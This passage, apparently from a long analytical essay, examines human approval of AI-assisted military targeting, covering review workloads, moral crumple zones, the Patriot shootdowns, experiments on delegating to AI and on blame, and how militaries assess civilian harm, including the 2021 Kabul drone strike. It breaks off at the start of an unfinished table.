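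| Approvers who must review each target | Minutes each, with no interruptions | Minutes each, with a quarter of the time lost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Two | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Three | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Requiring a second signature can add little protection, because with the same staff it halves the time for each review. Suppose one approver with 14.4 minutes catches 50% of the wrong targets, and an approver with 7.2 minutes catches 30%. Two approvers working independently for 7.2 minutes each would both miss 70% of 70%, or 49%, so together they would catch 51%, almost the same as one approver with the full time. If the second approver sees the first one's signature and trusts it, the pair would catch only 30%.

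These averages assume that targets arrive evenly. If 500 of them arrive within six hours, the ten people on duty can spend at most 7.2 minutes on each without building up a backlog. The time available for each target also shrinks if faster software doubles the daily list and the headquarters hires nobody. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, has warned that AI is on track to crowd out human decisions as the pace of strikes rises, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. If the approval staff doesn't grow, this can happen even when nobody is removed from the process.

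Approvers do not need to spend the same time on every file. If they gave 900 straightforward targets ten minutes each, they would have 54 minutes for each of the other 100. But someone has to decide which targets are straightforward. If staff sort them by the system's confidence scores, the errors with the highest scores will get the shortest review.

Analysts can spend far more time on a file before approval than the approver has. The headquarters would need 84 analysts on 12-hour shifts to spend an hour on each of the 1,000 targets. An approver could then reasonably sign after a few minutes, because the file would already have had more than an hour of attention. Review times reported from Gaza are hard to compare partly because they may refer to different stages of the work.

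Prior review helps the approver most when the file lists what the analysts checked, which sources they used and what they still doubted. The approver can then focus on those doubts instead of repeating the whole review. If the file contains only the word "validated", the approver has to take the analysts' work on trust. And if the analysts relied on the same outdated image that the system used, their review will have made everyone more confident in the same mistake.

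### The crumple zone and the reassuring rule

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish examined what happens when an organisation keeps a person in a process but gives them little control over it. She called that person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and bought it.

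One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take control when their speed readings were unreliable. Elish argues that accounts centred on pilot error overlook the people responsible for these conditions.

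Organisations can create a moral crumple zone without intending to. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report mainly about drones in disaster response, describes how a broad principle such as meaningful human control becomes a checklist, and then a prompt that an operator must confirm. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt. Longo warns that blame tends to fall on whoever is nearest to the system unless the organisation explicitly assigns responsibility by role.

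In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies, mainly for civilian uses of algorithms such as courts and public services. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. He also argues that the policies still reassure the public, which helps governments adopt systems that would otherwise be hard to defend. When something goes wrong, the overseer can be blamed instead of the agencies and suppliers.

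Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system. Green does not conclude that governments should take people out of the process.

The experiments on machine advice support part of Green's first step. People reject advice, as the Dutch participants did when they dismissed a teacher with a better score. Oversight requires them to reject it more often when it is wrong, and whether a participant did so depended a good deal on how well that person could identify aircraft unaided. Competent approvers with good information might therefore do better than Green's general claim suggests.

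A military version of Green's proposal would also need officials to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

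### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Patriot air defence system killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered many missiles used around the world and had not been narrowed to the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew electronically queried the aircraft's identity and received no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from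 the United States, so they could not easily draw on the wider air picture. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on false alarms.

The crew therefore had the authority to hold fire, but very little time and almost no independent information. The system reported an incoming missile, and the only separate check they made seemed to confirm it. This fits the first half of Elish's idea, that the person nearest the machine has little control. The second half, that this person takes the blame, fits less well, because the board did not blame the deaths on the crew alone. It listed contributing causes including the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training, the missing communications and the Tornado's own equipment.

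In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also looked beyond the individual operators. It found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that when accidents happen, people inside the organisation have often known about the hazard without acting on it. The paper also warns against leaving front-line users to control risk, because this passes responsibility down to them.

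The Hornet's loss bears more directly on Green's argument. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the Tornado was lost, crews kept their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before the system could fire. Ten days later, a Patriot system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, which was enough to launch because the system was in auto-fire mode. The officer had the same false track to go on, and the added human step did not clearly separate preparing to fire from firing.

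Green could cite this as a case in which an extra human step let a faulty system stay in use. But taking the system out of use would also have been dangerous, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, and the task force found that Patriots had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. The task force also recommended more operator involvement, better identification equipment and a better shared picture of the airspace. Its call for more operator involvement is compatible with Green's view that oversight has to be shown to work, but harder to reconcile with the idea that it usually can't.

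Two shootdowns also cannot show how well Patriot crews generally oversaw the system. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the inquiries started from the cases that ended in deaths. When a crew correctly held fire after a false alarm, there was no crash to investigate. Without a count of those cases, nobody can tell whether crews stopped most of the system's errors or hardly any.

### When one option remains

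In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of available choices affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always displayed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six selectable or greyed out those it rated unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

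In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale. Participants with only one option felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

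The single-option group also made the most accurate decisions, but this was largely due to the experiment's design. In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, the AI always left the correct action available, so participants in this group could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options, so removing bad options brought no detectable benefit until only the correct one remained.

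This creates a conflict for the system's designers. If the machine is reliable, giving the person only one option prevents the most crashes, because a person with a choice can choose badly. But someone with one option has little to be responsible for, and the organisation may have put them there so that a person would be responsible. Adding a second option preserves the feeling of responsibility but loses the gain in accuracy.

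Feeling responsible is a poor guide to whether someone had real control. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so a designer could probably restore much of the feeling by adding one useless option. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. In the final round, no available action could have prevented the crash, yet participants who had a choice of actions still felt more responsible. An approver may likewise sincerely accept blame for a death that nothing on the screen would have allowed them to prevent.

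The conflict would also change if the machine were less reliable. If the AI sometimes leaves the overseer only a wrong action, an overseer who can only accept it will approve every one of those errors. Giving the overseer a choice is then worthwhile, provided they catch more errors than they introduce.

These results may not apply directly to military approval. The participants were online volunteers with presumably little experience of drones, and nobody could get hurt. They had no enemy, no orders and no professional duty to examine the evidence. Rejecting every action also could not rescue a drone already in trouble, which may be why people did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. An approver's refusal usually does change the outcome, because it prevents the strike. A military approver who is able to refuse is therefore closer to the participants with two options than to those with one.

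### Refusals as evidence

Part of the case for human approval is that someone must answer for the decision. After the mistaken engagement in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own, so the commander did not have to work out which sensor or sniper to question first. A person who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to ask questions before approving it. Ramos would welcome AI that combines sensor reports and flags contradictions, but argues that in close combat a person must judge what people intend. The incident is better evidence that human approval makes someone answerable than that it makes decisions accurate, because a human judgement failed.

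Approval can also stop errors, and an armed force that relies on this defence should be able to show refusals. Suppose approvers receive 1,000 recommendations in a month, and an independent check of a random sample indicates that about 90 of the 1,000 are wrong. If the approvers refused ten, they stopped at most ten of the wrong recommendations. An auditor could work this out without judging any approver's reasoning. But if they refused 150, they might have stopped all of the wrong recommendations or none, so the auditor would have to check which ones they refused.

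A low number of refusals may also mean that analysts removed the bad targets earlier, so the independent check has to cover the list as it reaches the approvers. Commanders could test the approvers more directly by adding old files on sites that proved to be civilian, with a safeguard to stop any approval of those files from going further. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans to see whether screeners notice.

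The log also has to record what happens to each file after a refusal. Suppose each approver independently refuses half of the wrong targets, and staff take every refused file to a second approver. The second approver will approve half of the wrong targets that the first refused, so only a quarter of all wrong targets will stay refused. The first approver's record would still show a refusal, and the second approver might never learn of that refusal.

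Recording the conditions of each approval protects both the approver and the people a strike could harm. If the log shows that the approver had four minutes, one old image and no way to request another, a reviewer can question the commander who set the number of targets and the size of the staff.

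## Whether using AI reduces blame and felt responsibility

An officer who approves a strike on a machine's recommendation may expect some of the blame to fall on the machine if the strike goes wrong. This expectation combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: people hand decisions to AI to avoid responsibility, they feel less responsible afterwards, and other people blame them less. A commander might feel no guilt and still face a court martial, or might adopt the software to avoid blame and still be blamed by the public.

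### Giving a moral choice to a machine

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people on a choice between two charitable donations. A $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation would buy vitamin A for seven children. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on the group they were in. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, so they could gain only relief from making it by delegating.

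The first experiment involved 800 people, mostly students, and the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. When the delegate was an AI, 17% of participants delegated the choice, compared with 6.75% when it was a person. In the second experiment, which involved more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a person. In both experiments, people who found the choice very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy.

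These results show that people preferred the AI as a delegate, but not why. In the first experiment, 19% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility, and 44% wrote that it would make a better decision. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 44% and 4%. Because more people delegated to the AI, the number who gave responsibility as a reason was almost the same, at 13 out of 400 when the delegate was an AI and 12 out of 400 when it was a person. The number who expected a better decision was 30 for the AI and one for the person. These answers suggest that more people delegated to the AI because they trusted it, but people who had persuaded themselves to trust it would have written the same thing.

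### Ratings that rise with the stakes

The second experiment could better detect that kind of self-persuasion because it varied the stakes. Half the participants faced a real donation, while the others only had to say whether they would delegate a hypothetical one. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% when the choice was hypothetical to 29.7% when it was real. Delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%, which Hüholt and Szech had not predicted. They suggest that people feel they should decide for themselves if the alternative is another human.

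Participants then rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned to these groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. Real money does not improve an AI's moral choices, but it made believing in the AI more useful to people who could delegate to it, and only their ratings rose. This comes closer to showing motivated reasoning than the aircraft experiments do.

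The effect is small. A randomly chosen person from the AI group with the real choice would give a higher rating than one from the other AI group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so the typical participant still doubted that AI could do the job.

Another possible explanation is that participants who saw researchers trust an AI with real money reasonably inferred, without any motive, that it worked. One finding fits this explanation poorly. Ratings of AI's capacity for feelings such as compassion rose slightly when participants had a real choice, while ratings of its capacity to plan did not. Confidence in the researchers' software should have raised the planning ratings at least as much as the feeling ratings.

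Participants rated the AI after deciding whether to use it, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Such ratings would still be self-serving, but they would not explain why participants delegated. Wanting to save effort could also have led some to delegate, because people who kept a real choice had 20 seconds to make it, while those with a hypothetical choice never had to make one. But saving effort cannot be the whole explanation, since it would have increased delegation to people as well.

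A study of personnel decisions suggests that avoiding blame plays a weaker role. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would let an algorithm decide whom to promote or whom to dismiss. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, we would expect them to delegate dismissals more readily than promotions. Participants showed some tendency to do so, but it depended heavily on whether they had tested the algorithm first and how much they trusted its forecasts. Overall, reluctance to use the algorithm outweighed any wish to use it to avoid blame.

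### Feeling less responsible afterwards

People who delegated the donation rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who decided for themselves, and the drop was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. These ratings combine how responsible people felt, how responsible they wanted to be and whether they thought they had a duty to decide. For felt responsibility alone, the extra drop with an AI was 0.19 points. Participants chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt little responsibility may have delegated more often. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers controlled how many options each overseer had. Overseers with only one option felt less responsible.

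Vague instructions may help people avoid seeing what they are asking a machine to do. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) had 788 people use a slider with seven settings to instruct an algorithm to report ten die rolls for them. Participants earned more money for higher reported numbers. When the ends of the slider were labeled "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 31% chose the most dishonest setting and 11% chose full honesty. When the labels were "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", 20% chose the most dishonest setting and 30% chose full honesty.

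Showing participants in advance what the algorithm would report at each setting made no clear difference, although they studied the previews. They behaved better when the label named the wrong, but not when the mechanism was explained. A targeting threshold is similar to a slider, and staff can describe lowering it as "finding more targets" or as "listing more civilians by mistake". It is unknown whether officers would respond to the second label as these participants did. The officers' wrongdoing would be less clear-cut, since a lower threshold can have a legitimate purpose.

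People also seem to use AI as an excuse more for themselves than for others. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) ran three studies with 1,259 people on wrongs involving both a human and an AI. Participants assigned more responsibility to the AI for their own transgressions than for other people's, and judged themselves more leniently as a result. A general belief that machines deserve blame would not explain this difference, because it would apply equally to both. The double standard need not come from motivated reasoning, though, since people know, or think they know, that their own intentions were good, but don't know this about a stranger's.

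This gap between how people judge their own responsibility and how they judge someone else's matters to an investigator, whatever its cause. An approver may sincerely say that the system got it wrong, while a court or a bereaved family looking at the same facts may hold the approver responsible for signing.

### Whether other people are more lenient

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, let people express blame with real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved visual puzzles and then chose whether to submit their own answers or a delegate's. The choice affected another participant, who earned a bonus if a randomly selected answer was right. The delegate was another person for about half of the participants and, for the rest, an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The affected participants could add up to €4 to the chooser's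 pay or deduct up to €4, and set the amounts in advance for every possible case.

| Average payment after a bad outcome | Relied on own work | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Delegate was an algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Only the difference in the bottom row is statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine can help people evade punishment. All four averages are rewards, so "less punishment" here means a larger tip. The evidence that the rows differ from each other is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each row separately. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that, if the type of delegate made no difference, a gap this large between the rows would arise by chance about one time in five.

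Participants did not clearly take advantage of any leniency. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and that difference could be due to chance. Delegation was most common among participants who thought they had got more puzzles wrong, which is a sensible reason to delegate.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested legal scholars' and ethicists' prediction that officials would be blamed less for a mistake if they had followed an algorithm's advice and more if they had rejected it. Respondents in the United States read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge decided alone in some versions, and in others followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer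 or both.

In the first experiment, with 2,765 respondents, following the algorithm raised the blame on the judge by 9% of the scale compared with deciding alone, and rejecting it raised blame by about 6%. Neither effect was statistically significant in the second experiment, and advice from an algorithm made no more difference than advice from a probation officer. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended release, but they did not blame the judge any less. Some thought a judge who followed the algorithm had abandoned the duty to use their own judgement, and blamed the judge more for it.

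Observers in an experiment on selfish and generous choices also assigned most of the responsibility to the person who decided. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) used a scale from 0 (all the responsibility on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When someone followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so observers held the AI only slightly less responsible than the human adviser.

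Officials may expect AI to protect them from blame even when the public does not blame them less for using it. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's 2023 analysis of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright thinks judges expect the recommendation to take part of the blame for a mistake. Judges who trusted the algorithm would have behaved the same way, so the bail records alone cannot confirm the motive. If Albright is right, a mistaken expectation of less blame can change decisions as much as a correct one would.

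### Blame for military mistakes

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with the US public that varied how much the machine did by itself in a drone strike. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. In the experiments with judges, which two of the three researchers also worked on, using an algorithm did not reduce blame for the judge.

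Control probably explains the difference, since the judge made the decision in every version of the story, while the operator's part shrank as the drone became more autonomous. Respondents' trust in the system's reliability barely changed with its autonomy, so they do not seem to have excused the operator for relying on a more reliable machine.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) examined whether people blame humans less when they blame a machine more. In one study, 145 people read otherwise identical stories about accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". They blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine on a seven-point scale, but blamed the manager in charge of safety almost equally in both cases. In another study, people blamed a more sophisticated military robot more than a simpler one for a civilian's death, but did not blame the person responsible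 for its safe operation any less.

These results are consistent with the drone experiments if observers blame people less for outcomes they have less control over, unless preventing those outcomes is their job. An operator has less influence on the outcome when the drone acts alone, but a safety officer is still responsible for preventing accidents, however intelligent the robot is. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied the machine's autonomy and the person's stated duty separately.

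Using an AI does not seem to make the harm itself look less wrong. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. In the story, an aircraft piloted by either a human or an AI bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions.

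Refusing to strike can also bring blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about whether to launch a strike that endangers a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, while artificial agents received similar blame for either choice. An approver who expects more blame for cancelling has a reason to approve the strike even without trusting the machine's accuracy or hoping to shift blame onto it.

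### Soldiers as decision-makers

It is not clear that soldiers prefer to rely on AI when the moral stakes are highest. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the difference.

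Soldiers relied less on the software for the strikes likely to bring the most blame, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly wanted it as cover. They may still have wanted cover but thought that a named intelligence officer would protect them better than a program. That would fit the advice experiment, in which a human adviser took on slightly more responsibility than an AI. The researchers interpret the soldiers' choices as algorithm aversion, but their study, like the Dutch teacher experiments, only compares two sources of advice.

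Military hierarchy also affects felt responsibility even when no AI is involved. *Only giving orders?* (2018) measured people's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. Participants gave longer estimates when they acted under orders than when they chose freely, whatever the status of the person giving the orders.

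In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare someone else. Military training may therefore change how refusing feels, although cadets may have differed from civilians before they enlisted. A commander who demands more targets can make a software recommendation feel like an order. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to give soldiers the same orders with and without machine advice.

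### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from asking different people about different roles.

| Experiment | What the machine did | What was at stake | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hüholt and Szech | Made the whole choice | Donations, real for some | More delegation to an AI than to a person |
| Feier and colleagues | Did the whole task | Real pay | Larger rewards after failing through a machine than after failing alone |
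| Ozer and colleagues | Advised a judge | An invented case | No protection from blame |
| Zwald and colleagues | Ranged from no autonomy to full autonomy | An invented case | Less blame on the operator as autonomy rose |
| Dawtry and Callan | Was involved in an accident | Invented cases | Similar blame on the person in charge of safety |

Real stakes affect how people choose, since participants in the donation experiment behaved differently when the money was real. But real stakes do not explain the pattern of blame. Respondents who read invented stories had nothing to lose, yet they excused the drone operator and not the judge or the safety manager.

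How much of the decision the person kept better explains whether using AI reduces blame. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, treats automation as a range. Decision support belongs at the lower end, as does the judge's use of AI. On that basis, an approver should expect little protection from blame, especially since deciding is an approver's job, as it is a judge's.

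An approver with four minutes and one old image may in practice be closer to the drone operator. Observers can take these limits into account only if they know about them. After a bad strike, the best defence of an approver is evidence of how little they could check, but that evidence also undermines the armed force's assurance that a human was in control.

Expertise could increase or reduce blame. The public may defer to a trained officer's decision to follow a system, or may expect an officer to notice what a layperson would miss. Ozer and colleagues found some evidence that attitudes to expertise matter, as respondents with more trust in experts blamed the judge more for rejecting the algorithm. A military tribunal, whose members know the work, might react differently from either group.

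### From individual excuses to institutional blame avoidance

The political scientist Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) offers a way to connect these findings to commands and ministries. Hood treats blame as depending on the perception that someone suffered avoidable harm and the perception that a particular person or body was responsible for it. Officials can try to change either perception. Hood groups their methods into three types: presentational strategies use argument and publicity, agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else, and policy strategies favour procedures that are easy to defend.

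Officials might present a bad strike as the algorithm's mistake. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind, so how a spokesperson describes the software could matter. But the experiments with judges and robots suggest that blaming the machine does little to protect a person with a recognised duty from blame. That may be one reason the Israeli military stressed the human analyst's role when answering questions about Lavender. By saying that a professional checked each target, the military can argue that the harm was unavoidable. If it said that the software failed, people could ask who chose it.

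Agency strategies give a ministry a reason to want a person in the process. Feier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people shifted blame to a human delegate even when the delegate had no real power over the outcome. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. A human approver with little control might therefore protect a ministry from blame better than the software would. But those experiments involved small sums and single decisions, and the human delegates in the puzzle experiment gave no clear protection.

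Decision-support software also suits policy strategies, because it can produce a score, a timestamp and a record for every case. An officer who followed the rule can point to the record whether or not the rule was a good one. Officials can want a defensible procedure without wanting to escape blame, since a fixed procedure can also prevent arbitrary decisions. But if they learned that another method was more accurate but harder to document, and kept the software anyway, that would be evidence that they valued protection from blame over accuracy, provided that cost or speed did not explain the choice.

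Hood also distinguishes the interests of leaders, middle managers and front-line staff. After a bad strike, a minister may want the record to show that a trained officer made the decision, while the officer may want it to show that headquarters set the threshold and the workload. A software supplier may prefer to say that its product only advises. Each group has a reason to describe the same software differently, and the claim that "the institution" shifts blame to AI obscures this conflict.

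The experiments are hard to apply to a ministry mainly because respondents were told exactly what the algorithm had recommended and what the judge had done. After a real strike, the ministry holds most of that information and decides when to release it. AI could therefore reduce blame by making it harder to see who decided what, even if it made no one more lenient. Researchers could test this by giving some respondents the full sequence of decisions behind a mistaken strike and telling others only that the target came from an AI-assisted process. If the second group blamed the commander less, the missing information would explain the difference.

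## How militaries investigate their own strikes

The armed force that carries out a strike usually has the video, the logs and most of the witnesses. In the United States, it also runs the first inquiry, called a civilian harm assessment, to establish whether its operations killed or injured civilians. A commander who wants to know why can order a separate investigation.

### From a report to a published result

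*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a Department of Defense instruction, sets out the procedure for all US operations in which the use of force could harm civilians. It assigns the work to an assessment cell in each combatant command, the headquarters that runs operations in a region. Units must tell the cell about any sign that they may have caused civilian casualties. The cell must also consider reports from aid groups, journalists, social media and residents, and should ask the source for any missing date, time or place.

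In an initial review, staff look for other reports of the same event and search operational records for a US strike near that place and time. If they find no such strike, they can recommend closing the case. The reviewers must be objective and not have been directly involved in the strike, but they may belong to the command that carried it out, and they search that command's logs. If someone logged the strike at the wrong coordinates, reviewers can mistake a true report for a false one.

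For cases that go further, assessors must consider all reasonably available information, from drone video and intelligence reports to witness interviews. They decide whether US operations "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. Under the instruction, they do not need imagery to conclude this. A reason to believe that civilians died is enough, unless other information gives a stronger reason to believe they did not. A finding of harm does not mean that anyone broke the law.

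The commander, or someone the commander appoints, then approves the assessment, sends it back with guidance or gives it to another unit. New information can reopen a case. The command must publish the status and results of its cases at least once a quarter, but the commander may withhold or delay details to protect secrets, privacy or an ongoing investigation, or to avoid spreading disinformation.

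The same commander is therefore accountable for the operation, controls approval of the finding and has a say in what the public learns. That gives the commander a stake in what the assessment finds. The file doesn't show whether a commander sent an assessment back because it was sloppy or because it was unwelcome, so an auditor would have to compare how often commanders returned equally well-supported findings of harm and of no harm.

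### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, attacked Kabul airport during the US evacuation of Afghanistan, killing 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. The strike killed Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children, according to OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021).

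JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) recounts that US Central Command first announced that the strike had eliminated an imminent ISIS-K threat. Central Command cited a large second explosion as a sign that the car had held explosives. About six hours after the strike, it acknowledged that civilians might have died, but on 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike "righteous".

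On 10 September, The New York Times published a reconstruction based on security-camera footage and interviews. It reported that Ahmadi had spent the day running errands and driving colleagues, and that the containers in the car had held water. The newspaper found no evidence of a second explosion.

A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike a mistake and apologised. According to the transcript, CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), US leaders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting, about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. One recurring report was that ISIS-K would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. At 8:52 on the morning of the strike, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the command linked to ISIS-K. Drones followed it for eight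 hours while men loaded and unloaded bags and jugs, some of which the people watching took for explosives. McKenzie said the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car.

The first suspicion had some basis. McKenzie still linked the compound to ISIS-K, and said that rockets were launched from there the next day. The later sightings were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If jugs of water and jugs of explosive look alike from the air, seeing a man load jugs should not strengthen the suspicion. But people who watch such activity for eight hours can still feel that it confirms what they suspected.

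The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered another inquiry by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who was outside the strike planners' chain of command. Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a short Department of Defense fact sheet, reports that Said found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret new evidence as supporting it. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child at the time. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians.

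These findings indicate that the error came more from expectation than from desire. The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack and to fear missing one, but nothing published suggests that they wanted this car to be the one carrying a bomb. After the strike, senior officers vouched for it in public, which gave them a reason to want it to be justified. McKenzie said that he had opened an investigation within 24 hours. Asked how far it had relied on the newspaper's work, he replied that it had used all available sources. It is therefore unclear whether the command would have corrected itself as soon, or at all, without the press.

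Said left discipline to the chain of command. Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, for recommendations. They proposed no punishment, and Austin agreed in December. The Pentagon's spokesman said the case for personal accountability was not strong enough, according to Inquirer's *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021). McKenzie had thus advised on whether anyone should face consequences for a strike he had repeatedly defended and declared himself fully responsible for. Someone with no stake might have given the same advice, since Said had found no negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, which is close to Bovens's problem of many hands.

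The published findings on the Kabul strike do not mention AI. People watching ordinary video made the error, and an inquiry with full access to them ended without anyone being held personally accountable. Said called the strike unique and warned against drawing wider lessons. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected that this kept the findings too narrow.

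### What 1,311 assessments show

Evidence from other strikes supports that objection. The New York Times used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the resulting series. The military judged 216 of the reports (16%) credible. Its investigators visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

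A low acceptance rate does not by itself show bias, because other forces were bombing the same cities and many reports lacked a usable time or place. The newspaper's reporters therefore went to the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. They found causes that differed from those in the files.

| Factor in the harm | Military's records | Sites the newspaper visited |
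|---|---|---|
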